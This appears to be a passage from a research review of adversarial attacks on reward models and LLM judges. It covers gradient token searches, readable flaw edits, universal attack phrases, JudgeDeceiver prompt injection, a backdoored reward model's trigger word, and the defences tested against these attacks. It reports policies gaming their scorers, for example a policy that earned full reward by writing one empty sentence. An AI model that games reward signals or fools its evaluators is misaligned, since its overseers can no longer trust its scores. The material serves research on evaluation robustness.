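Extra attempts hardly helped the shuffled attack on the Qwen model. At least one of the eight answers succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts, but all eight failed on the other six, which accounts for 48 of the attack's 57 failures. GPT-5's answers to those six prompts may have had unusually high scores. In two examples in the paper, GPT-5's answers scored 14.38 and 18.50, and the second score is well above the shuffled attack's average.

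At least one version of the attack depended on long texts. Zhang and colleagues took the answers that Qwen3-8B had written to attack the Llama model and truncated them at intervals of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. The average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped to more than 30 at the full 2,048.

The researchers attribute this jump to length, but the ending could matter just as much. Cutting a text short also removes its last words, and a reward model of this type usually computes its score from its internal state after the final token. Training may also have contributed, because it rewarded the policy for the score of the complete text, not the scores of shorter pieces. The test does show that an attack can look harmless when only part of it is scored.

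### Strange text is not enough

The reward models did not give high scores to all text unlike their training data. The random tokens were just as meaningless as the successful attacks, but their average score was negative on both reward models (−7.94 on the Qwen model). On the Llama model, the shuffled answers from the untrained policy scored even lower than the random tokens.

High-scoring gibberish exists, but it is rare. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,048-token sequences has more than 10,000 digits. A few hundred random samples are very unlikely to include a high-scoring one, but a search can use small differences between low scores to move towards one.

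Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found more evidence that strange text usually scores badly. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A model with two billion parameters gave its highest scores mostly to words for love, hope and wonder. The researchers then used GCG to search for longer answers that this model would score as high or as low as possible. The highest-scoring answers were often ungrammatical but still addressed the question, and the top one scored 9.68. The lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code and scored about −17.

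Similar fragments appear in the successful TOMPA attacks, so the fragments don't have a fixed effect on the score. The two experiments used different reward models, and the GCG answers were far shorter than TOMPA's. GCG also replaces tokens without adding or removing any, so a search that starts with a short text cannot find a very long one that would work.

### When the text must stay readable

The comparison by Tamber and colleagues suggests that an attack can be more readable without becoming weaker, which matters if people will read the text. Their model-guided swaps were much easier to read than their gradient-guided swaps, which tended to produce nonsense. The model-guided swaps also succeeded more often and in fewer rounds on both reward models described above. This may be because reward models tend to favour common words, as Christian and colleagues found for most of their models,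 and a language model is likely to propose such words. Many of the edited sentences are still odd, however, and the attack does not have to preserve their meaning.

Fluent text can also fool reward models without any search. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For most pairs, lawyers wrote or revised answers to legal questions, and GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark. Across eight reward models, the flawed answer scored higher between 16% and 32% of the time on average.

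The flaws behind those averages differed widely in how often they worked. Removing an answer's caveats worked between 23% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. One type of faulty reasoning never worked against six of the eight models. An attacker who can see the scores could try several flaws and keep the most effective, so these averages probably understate what a readable attack can achieve.

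The choice of edit affects the results of attacks on process reward models too. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested three edits to worked solutions that left the final answer unchanged. Adding or reordering steps influenced the rewards more than making the wording sound more confident. The reordering attack moved only steps whose logical dependencies allowed it, so a broken argument could not explain a change in score.

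Readable attacks can also be found using feedback from the scorer. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), a language model proposes features that a reward model might wrongly favour, described in plain English, and refines them over several rounds. This search found that Skywork-V2-8B often preferred answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Repeated refinement also worked better than generating many proposals at once and picking the best, which suggests that feedback helps even when the attacker is searching for features described in words instead of for tokens.

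Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, build fluency into the search itself. To write a bad answer with a high score, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences. At each step, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

r(x, text so far + token) + α log π(token | x, text so far)

The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished answer. The second favours tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, and α controls the weight given to fluency. The method can choose only tokens on the policy's shortlist, even if another token would raise the score more.

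Two simpler methods, random edits and prompting a language model to change particular attributes of an answer, did not use the reward model to guide the search. They worked about as well as the guided search at getting high scores for bad answers. The guided search was clearly better only at the reverse task, writing good answers that the reward model would score badly. These experiments used Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, so simple edits may be less effective against newer reward models.

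Zhang and colleagues classify Adv-RM's output as readable, but that is generous, because its answers can contain long stretches of nonsense. Comparing Adv-RM with TOMPA is therefore not a direct test of readable attacks against unreadable ones. Adv-RM's formula doesn't reward fluency, and its text is closer to ordinary language than TOMPA's mainly because the policy starts as a chatbot and nothing scrambles its words.

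The success rates aren't comparable either. Adv-RM's answers had to outscore ordinary answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while TOMPA's had to outscore GPT-5's. But Adv-RM's answers also had to be worse according to a gold judgement, whereas TOMPA's could be assumed to be worse. The reward models were different too, and neither team tried the other's attack. Both kinds of search can succeed almost every time, but these results don't show how much harder an attack becomes when the text has to make sense.

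## Why is one reward model fooled where another is not?

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each published reward model it attacked, and the same attack can fool one reward model but not another. Reward models differ in size, in what their developers trained them to predict, and in which features of a text they rely on. Published models usually differ in all three, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference mattered.

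### Three process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues compared three process reward models for mathematics: Skywork-1.5B, Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. After each step of a solution, the Skywork models estimate the probability that it will reach the right answer. The researchers therefore took the last step's score as the score of the whole solution. Qwen-7B looks for the first wrong step, so they took its lowest step score:

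Skywork: R = r_n

Qwen: R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)

The first tests involved no search. GPT-4o changed worked solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the changes left the reasoning intact, and the other four should have lowered the score. Only the two larger models took these tests. Rewording, padding, trimming and reordering the text changed their average scores by 0.04 at most. An appendix gives the average effects of the other four changes:

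| Change | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The main text of the paper describes the first row differently. There, Skywork-7B reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question, most often by about 0.8, while Qwen-7B hardly reacts. In the appendix, Qwen-7B has the larger average drop. Skywork-7B's changes have a standard deviation s of 0.25, and −0.8 lies d = 0.60 below their average. The share of solutions that lost 0.8 or more can therefore be at most

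s² / (s² + d²) = 0.0625 / 0.4225 = 15%

That is not reliable detection, so either the description or the table must be wrong. Swapping the table's columns would not fix the problem, because Qwen-7B reacts more strongly to false assumptions in both the main text and the table.

According to the main text, Qwen-7B's score changes for false assumptions cluster near −1 and near 0. That fits the average of −0.78 if roughly three-quarters of the solutions lost almost their whole score. According to a caption in the appendix, Qwen-7B misses these errors, but by the table's figures it misses only a minority of them, and Skywork-7B probably misses many more. The comparison is rough because a solution with a low starting score cannot drop far, and the table omits the starting scores.

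In a summary for general readers, Tiwari and colleagues describe such models as "more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". This description fits Skywork-7B's weak response to false assumptions, but it doesn't explain why Qwen-7B's score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in a question were changed, since that change leaves the solution just as fluent.

### Adding tokens, then training a policy

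For the second test, the researchers searched for a sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Each position in the sequence began as a mixture of every token in the vocabulary, and gradients showed how to adjust the mixture. The search maximised

average reward − λ × entropy

Entropy is high when a position is spread over many tokens and zero when it is entirely on one. Raising λ over 1,000 rounds pushed each position towards a single real token. The researchers ran this search on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tried the resulting tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 competition.

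| Model | 2024 problems, no tokens | 2024 problems, 100 tokens | 2025 problems, no tokens | 2025 problems, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack on Skywork-1.5B clearly transferred to new problems. Scores cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 over eight solutions means each scored at least 0.39. The average was 0.529 with 50 tokens and 0.335 with one. Many of the tokens were ordinary connecting words, the kind that introduce a conclusion in a proof. Skywork-7B's rise of 0.057 is much weaker evidence, since a single solution gaining 0.46 would produce it.

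The researchers also measured how far they could alter the tokens before the reward fell. On Skywork-1.5B, the region of high reward around the 100 optimised tokens was about twice as large as the region around random ones, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence. But the attack failed on Qwen-7B, which had the largest such region of the three models, so the size of the region is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed.

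The third test trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Qwen-7B had resisted the optimised tokens best, but with it as the scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would work step by step, and then stop.

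To find out how the policy had won over Skywork-1.5B, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. They attribute the part of the gain that disappeared to style:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 suggests that the policy had found wording that the scorer favoured. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also reworded the untrained policy's solutions and scored them with Skywork-1.5B. The other 57% of the gain could come from tricks that rewording doesn't remove, such as a more elaborate structure. It isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy stayed near zero.

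These problems were also far too hard for the policy. It solved only 3–4% of them, so it had almost no way to raise its reward by solving more. It might have exploited the scorer less on easier problems. The study therefore shows that both scorers can be fooled during training, but not how often this would happen on problems suited to the policy.

### Size or the minimum over steps

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork-7B resisted the tokens because it is larger, and that its internal representations may be more spread out and so harder to manipulate with a few added words. They attribute Qwen-7B's resistance to the use of the lowest step score. They say that raising one step's score lowers another's, so the minimum never improves.

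Taking the minimum step score blocks attacks that append a high-scoring step to the end of a solution. These models score each step using only the question and the text up to that point, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier scores. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, appending a step that scores 1.0 raises the last-step score from 0.8 to 1.0 but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

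For this reason, the researchers put the tokens after the solution for the Skywork models and between the question and the solution for Qwen-7B. This made the attack on Qwen-7B possible but the comparison unequal. The tokens were right beside the point where the Skywork models' score is read, while in Qwen-7B they had to influence the scores of later steps, with whole sentences of mathematics in between. The difference in results could come from the position of the tokens instead of the minimum.

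When the tokens come first, every step's score can rise together, and using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this. The individual step scores could show whether one step lowers another's score, as the explanation proposes, but the paper reports only the overall scores.

It is also unclear whether the search was effective against Qwen-7B. On the 2024 problems, which it was optimising for, its best result was 0.437, well below the 0.658 that the same solutions scored with no added tokens. Taking the minimum over steps may hinder the search, because the gradient depends only on the lowest-scoring step, which can change from one round to the next. In that case, the gradients would be a poor guide even if high-scoring tokens existed.

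There are similar signs for Skywork-7B. One optimised token lowered its score on the 2024 problems from 0.287 to 0.222, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50. A search that performs worse with more freedom probably hasn't found the best tokens available. Longer searches from several starting points could test this, as the listed settings include only one random seed.

The reinforcement learning results suggest that using the minimum step score is a weaker defence than it seemed. The minimum can only fall or stay the same as a solution gets longer. If each step has a 90% chance of being free of errors, and the steps are independent, a ten-step solution has only a 35% chance of containing none. A policy can avoid that risk by writing a single empty sentence. Using the minimum therefore prevents an attacker from raising the score by adding text, but it also rewards a policy for leaving the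 solution out.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a policy rewarded for the sum of its step scores learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem, since adding steps can earn more reward. The paper's alternative is to reward each step according to the lowest score from that step onwards. In the example shown, this made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect one. The sum encouraged extra text, while Qwen-7B's minimum encouraged almost none, which supports the idea that the rule for combining step scores influences how a policy cheats.

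Each model's training goal may matter just as much. An empty opening sentence contains no mistake, so a model trained to detect mistakes can correctly give it full marks. A model trained to estimate the chance of eventual success should score it lower, because the sentence makes no progress. When a policy was trained against Skywork-1.5B, empty sentences did not earn high scores, but elaborate, flawed arguments did. A direct test would train two scorers of the same size from the same language model, one for each goal, and combine each scorer's step scores under both rules. Tiwari and colleagues changed the model, the goal, the combining rule and the position of the tokens all at once. They also never trained a policy against Skywork-7B, so the token attack is the only test of size in their study.

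### Do larger scorers resist better?

A clean test of size would change only the number of parameters and keep the training data and method fixed. The closest test on recent reward models is by Tamber and colleagues, who attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. The developers trained these models on 26 million preference pairs, with no adversarial training as far as Tamber and colleagues know. The brackets below show the average number of editing rounds.

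| Parameters | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.5% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.0% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with every editing attack, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Gradient-guided swaps even needed fewer rounds on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the 1-billion-parameter model. Inserted sentences raised the score more often on larger models, but they rarely worked on any of them.

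This test is still imperfect because the two smaller models started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, so the underlying language models differ in more than size. There is also only one reward model of each size, and a second training run might have produced a different order. But the results are hard to reconcile with a rule that larger reward models are safer.

The same experiments suggest that training can matter more than size. Tamber and colleagues built their own undefended reward model from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the starting point of the middle Skywork model, but used far fewer preference pairs. Crude edits succeeded 93.3% of the time on their model and 57.3% on Skywork's, a 36-point difference between models of the same size. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters within the Skywork series changed the rate by only 2 points. Skywork's lower rate at 3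 billion parameters may be due to the extra data, its developers' training method, or both.

Size appears to help more when the flawed answers are readable. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs good answers with flawed versions of them. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored the good answer higher 79.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the 1.8-billion-parameter version. The larger model did better on ten of the 13 kinds of flaw, worse on two and equally well on one. The two models come from the same developer but may not have been trained identically.

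Comparisons between families are less clear. In Liu and colleagues' table, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 has a lower average than either of two smaller Skywork models, but compared with each of them it does better on six kinds of flaw, worse on five and equally well on two. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that InternLM2 does worse on most kinds of flaw.

A weakness can also be very specific. Removing caveats fooled GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, 79% of the time, but another flaw in the same category (answers that try too hard to please the user) fooled it only 1% of the time.

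Older experiments controlled size more carefully, but the models were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) varied reward model size and the amount of training data separately. Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger models and more data both generally gave better gold scores after optimisation. Below that amount, models of every size did little better than chance. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), reward models with 160 million parameters also consistently led to better gold scores than ones with 70 million, especially when the researchers combined several of them.

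These results needn't contradict those from the editing attacks. A policy that starts from ordinary answers mostly encounters errors that are common in such answers, and a larger model may make fewer of them. An editing attack searches for any error it can reach, however rare, so it may still succeed against a model with fewer errors. This would explain why size helped in ordinary optimisation but not against the edits, but nobody has run both tests on a set of models that differ only in size.

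Even two reward models of the same size, trained the same way, can differ in how easily they are fooled. The 2022 study proposed that reward models with equal loss on held-out preference data would be equally robust, whatever their size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported a counterexample among several reward models with 44 million parameters. The one with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. The models were very small and the differences in loss were minor, so this only suggests that ordinary test performance can miss differences in robustness.

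### What small rewordings reveal

If neither size nor accuracy explains which scorers are vulnerable, what they learned to reward may explain it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making 28 kinds of change to the answer pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. The changes included adding quotation marks or typing errors, paraphrasing the text, and renaming variables in code. Both answers usually received the same kind of change, so the better answer should have stayed better.

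Ten leading preference models, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, all lost accuracy when the original pairs were changed. Seven were reward models that scored each answer, and three were language models that read both answers and chose one. On some of the more adversarial changes, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate of the seven on 18 of the 28 changes, so the original ranking is a poor guide to which model is most stable.

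A reward model can be fooled if it relies on the format of an answer, and the clearest example comes from mathematics. In every mathematical pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, one reward model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. At least part of its high score had therefore come from recognising the format, and someone could exploit this by putting the final answer of a wrong solution in a box.

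The researchers applied most of these changes to both answers and did not search for the most damaging version, so the changes are not attacks in the usual sense. They show that a scorer's preference is unstable, but not that an attacker can push it in a chosen direction. The researchers expect changes designed for a particular model to do more damage.

They also tried to train the instability away. For each training answer y with a human rating s, Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and a new term penalised any difference between the two scores:

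loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating. The second, with weight α = 10, keeps the score the same when the wording changes. The table shows accuracy before and after these changes, averaged over all of them.

| Type of pair | Ordinary training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
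| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Paraphrase training made accuracy more stable in all four groups but lowered it on the original pairs. On safety pairs, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the ordinary model both before and after the changes, and its accuracy dropped less only because it started lower. Surprisingly, most of the benefit came on changes the model had not seen in training. On reasoning pairs, paraphrases lowered its accuracy slightly more than they lowered the ordinary model's.

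The improved stability had some practical value. A language model judge preferred the results of paraphrase training to those of ordinary training in up to 59% of comparisons, whether the answers were chosen by best-of-n selection from 64 candidates or written by a policy trained on answers chosen this way.

Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores did not protect it against attacks that search for high-scoring edits. Tamber and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model this way, using a penalty. At the strongest setting, crude edits still succeeded 92.3% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 96.0%, compared with 93.3% and 95.3% on the ordinary model. A paraphrase is a single rewording, usually a sensible one, whereas these attacks try thousands of versions and keep the ones that score best, so they can still find unusual rewordings that fool the model.

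### Looking inside a preference model

Testing inputs one by one can show that a scorer favours a certain format, but the researcher has to think of the format first. Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for such habits. While a reward model reads a text, its internal state at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list, h, as a longer one, z, in which nearly all the entries are zero:

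z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line uses the active entries to rebuild the original state. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers call each entry a feature and interpret it by reading the passages where it is most active. They can also set it to zero, rebuild the internal state and see how the reward changes. This step matters because a feature can be active in high-scoring text without causing the high score.

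In one 7-billion-parameter preference model, built on the very old language model GPT-J, this approach showed that scores depended partly on crude features of the text. The researcher trained autoencoders on six layers, each with about 32,000 features, and looked at the 2,000 preference pairs with the widest gaps in score. The researcher used a quick approximation to find the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, then removed them one at a time. Some features lowered the score when text was repetitive or contained a web address. Others raised it when the text included an exchange of thanks or the assistant admitted that the user was right.

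The features were then used to write high-scoring answers by hand. Surrounding a correct answer about the capital of France with polite thanks raised its score considerably, and removing four features cancelled most of the gain. Apologising and agreeing with the user also raised the score, and this worked on several other factual questions. However, removing the features for web addresses did not close the score gap between answers with and without web addresses, so the autoencoder's features were only part of the explanation.

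One objection is that the hand-written answers were out of distribution, since the assistant seldom or never thanked anyone this way in the training conversations. The model may score ordinary answers sensibly and fail only on unfamiliar ones, in which case the features reveal little about how it normally scores answers. The researcher thought this was probably true of the thanks. This matters for understanding the model, but the failure still leaves it open to attack, because an attacker can write unfamiliar text. The more serious limitation is that the preference model is old. It was also trained on inconsistent comparisons and separated good answers from bad ones poorly, so newer models may not behave the same way.

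Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied the method to newer reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They compared each feature's total activity in chosen and rejected answers, h⁺ and h⁻, using

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here C is an average that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then read passages that activated the top-ranked features and rated how relevant each feature was to safety. This left 32 features. In a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings for over 80%.

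GPT-4o described the top feature as representing harmful or discriminatory content, yet its s value of +0.59 means it was more active in the answers people chose. The feature might respond to refusals that discuss harmful content, or the label might be wrong, which is a reason to treat such labels carefully. Shi and colleagues show that the features as a set contain useful information, because they helped pick out training pairs with an unusually strong influence on a model's safety scores, but this doesn't confirm the meaning of any one feature.

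### Are there unstable features?

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to explain why harmless changes reverse a preference. The researchers propose that reward models rely on unstable features, which help predict people's choices in ordinary text but shift when the wording changes. For each pair, they measure how much a feature j separates the two answers,

d_j = |z_j(better answer) − z_j(worse answer)|

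and call the feature unstable if the average of d_j shifts by more than a chosen threshold after a change that should not affect the preference.

The researchers tried two main kinds of change on four reward models. In the first, they used gradients to find the five most influential tokens in each answer, and GPT-4o reworded the text there for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if the model's preference reversed. In the second, they added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, trying five pairs of remarks in turn. The table gives results for pairs of answers about safety. The last two columns count only pairs that the model had initially ranked correctly.

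| Reward model | Initial accuracy | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

Models that were more accurate before the attack reversed their preferences less often. A model suited to the data probably ranks the answers by wider margins, which are harder to overturn. That may explain the table better than any special stability. The last model contains a deliberate backdoor, and a single trigger word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences. On questions about factual accuracy, both Skywork models initially ranked only 28.4% of the pairs correctly, and added remarks reversed 85.0% and 71.9% of those. Many of these correct rankings may have been close calls that the models got right by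 luck.

The added remarks are also more harmful than the researchers assume. A good answer becomes worse when it ends by warning that it may be misleading, and a reader might reasonably think less of it.

To see whether unstable features could reveal a reversed preference, the researchers trained a classifier to tell altered pairs from originals. For rewordings on Skywork-V2-Llama, it was right 94.6% of the time when it used the autoencoder's features and 50.9% when it used the model's internal state directly. But when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with the features fell to 72.5%. The classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. It would be useful to know whether it also flags rewordings that left the preference unchanged.

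Removing the suspect features provides a better test of whether they cause the reversals. The researchers suppressed the 200 features that had increased most after the changes, and compared this with suppressing 200 features chosen at random. On Poisoned-Reward-7B, the share of reversed preferences that returned to normal was:

| Cause of the reversal | Suspect features suppressed | Random features suppressed |
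|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added remarks | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Rewording | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The trigger word clearly works through a small set of features, and the added remarks partly do. For rewording, disturbing the suspect features was no better at restoring the original preference than disturbing random ones. The rewording procedure stops as soon as the preference reverses, so many of these pairs are probably so close to even that almost any disturbance could reverse them again. The researchers suggest that rewording has a more diffuse effect, involving features that also carry legitimate meaning. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a few identifiable unstable features cause the reversals from rewording.

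A second repair left the reward model unchanged and applied a correction to its score, learned from all the features. On Skywork-V2-Llama, this restored 81.3% of the preferences that added remarks had reversed, and 68.7% when the remarks used new wording. It restored only 20.5% of the preferences that rewording had reversed.

Liu and colleagues found that some weaknesses lie in the last step of the calculation, where the reward model multiplies its final internal state h by a fixed list of weights w to get the score. They collected pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference between the two internal states for each kind of flaw. They then changed only the weights:

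w_new = w − αPw

P picks out the part of w that lies along those average differences. With α at 1, the edit removes that part, so the score no longer responds to those differences. On new pairs with the same kinds of flaw, the edit raised the share of correct preferences by 15 to 36 percentage points across the eight models. The rest of the network was unchanged, so its internal state must already have contained information that distinguished good answers from flawed ones, which the original final weights used badly.

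The best value of α was above 1 for every model, so the edited scorers penalised these differences rather than just ignoring them. GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed answers used to find the differences, so the scorers may have been partly penalising its style. That can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the eight models also improved on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark.

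## Are language-model judges safer when they compare, reason first or use a different prompt?

Without retraining an LLM judge, its operator can have it compare two answers instead of grading one, let it reason before giving a verdict, or rewrite its instructions. In published tests, each change has stopped some attacks and failed against others. The best-known evidence that comparison is safer comes from one kind of attack on one old model.

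Only a scorer that reads both answers together can benefit from comparing them. A reward model that outputs a number scores each answer separately, so raising an answer's score increases its margin over every rival by the same amount. An LLM judge with both answers in its prompt can assess each in light of the other, so text that earns a high grade on its own may not win beside a rival.

### A phrase that raises any score

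Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for universal attack phrases that could be added to the end of any text. They attacked FlanT5-xl, a long-outdated model with 3 billion parameters, on a benchmark of summaries (16 for each of 100 articles) and one of conversational replies (six for each of 60 dialogues).

The search built each phrase one word at a time. For the summaries, it took two from each of 20 articles, tried every entry in an English word list at the end of all 40, and kept the word with the highest average score. It then looked for the best word to follow the first, and so on up to four:

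next word = the w that maximises the average of score(text + phrase so far + w)

When the judge compared summaries, the search instead maximised the probability that the judge would prefer the one with the phrase. The researchers ran a separate search for each format and tested the phrases on the other 80% of the articles and dialogues. The table shows the effect of four words.

| Quality judged | Average score out of 5 | Chance of winning a comparison |
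|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

A five-point score and a probability are hard to compare, so Raina and colleagues also ranked each attacked summary against the other 15 for its article. A phrase with no effect would give an average rank of 8.5. For overall quality, the four-word phrase brought the average rank to 1.03 with absolute scoring but only to 7.96 with comparison. The absolute scores had barely differed before the attack, with averages from 3.61 to 3.79 across the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so a modest rise was enough to pass them all.

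Raina and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that a phrase has to win whatever text the judge compares it with, whereas in absolute scoring it only has to push one number up. The other concerns order. The researchers showed each pair both ways round and averaged the results:

P(i beats j) = ½ [F(i, j) + 1 − F(j, i)]

Suppose a phrase makes the judge pick the first text 90% of the time, wherever the phrase appears. The attacked summary, which contains the phrase, then wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. To succeed, a phrase must push the judge toward the first text when the attacked summary comes first and toward the second text when it comes second.

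The researchers tested this second explanation by fixing the attacked summary's position and searching for a phrase again. The best phrase raised the summary's chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0% when it was shown first and from 58.5% to 62.6% when it was shown second. Those gains are still small, so order doesn't explain most of the difference. The study did not test the first explanation.

The search for attack phrases may have been weak. For overall summary quality, the chance of winning was 52.8% with a one-word phrase, 46.5% with two words, 54.5% with three and 51.3% with four, so the two-word phrase was worse than no phrase. Refining the four-word phrase with GCG barely changed the average rank (7.96 to 7.88), but GCG also made the successful absolute-scoring phrase worse, so it was not a demanding test.

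The judge was also more accurate on overall summary quality when it compared, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.55, against 0.25 when it scored. That accuracy might have made it harder to fool. For the continuity of replies, however, the two correlations were almost equal (0.44 and 0.43), and the phrase still had a large effect on scores and a small one on comparisons.

### Attacks designed for the comparison

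Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, attacked judges that compare answers. Their method, JudgeDeceiver, inserts a sequence of tokens into the attacker's answer to one chosen question to try to make the judge pick that answer whatever the others contain. The attacker doesn't need to see the real rival answers. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker uses public language models to generate stand-in rivals from varied prompts, then optimises the sequence against those.

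The search uses gradients to find token swaps that reduce

loss = L_verdict + αL_option + βL_perplexity

The first term is small when the judge is likely to write a verdict in favor of the attacker's answer. The second focuses on the token that gives the answer's position in the list. The third is the average of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over the inserted sequence, which discourages unnatural-looking text. The weights α and β set the balance among the terms.

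Shi and colleagues report high success rates for their attack, JudgeDeceiver, on OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both now old, including when the position of the attacked answer changed. Comparing answers therefore doesn't protect judges in general, though it may still make universal phrases hard to find. JudgeDeceiver's task was easier in one respect, because its text has to work for only one question. It also used a different search and different judges, so the two studies don't show how much more effort an attacker needs when the judge compares answers.

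In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a testing framework called RobustJudge and used it to run 15 attacks and eight defences across 13 judge models. The strongest attack combined several hand-written injection tricks. On translations, it succeeded 94.55% of the time against absolute scoring and 51.06% against pairwise comparison.

The two rates measure different things, however. For absolute scoring, with grades out of ten and an automatic measure of quality between 0 and 1, an attack counts as a success if

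0.1 × (change in grade) − (change in quality) > 0

A bad answer meets this criterion if its grade rises from 3 to 4 out of ten, even though it would still lose to a good one. An answer also meets it if its grade stays at 3 while the inserted text lowers its measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35. In a comparison, the attack succeeds only if the judge rejects a reference answer in favour of one that the researchers deliberately made bad.

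A pairwise rate of 51% is ambiguous. The attack could be steering the judge towards the bad answer on half the pairs, or it could be leaving the judge unable to tell the answers apart. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would fail to choose the reference answer exactly half the time. The rate also includes any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

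Judges seem to be safer when they compare more candidates. When Li and colleagues gave OpenChat-3.5 more answers to choose from, it picked the attacked one less often, with the sharpest drop between two candidates and three. Part of that drop would happen by chance, because a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

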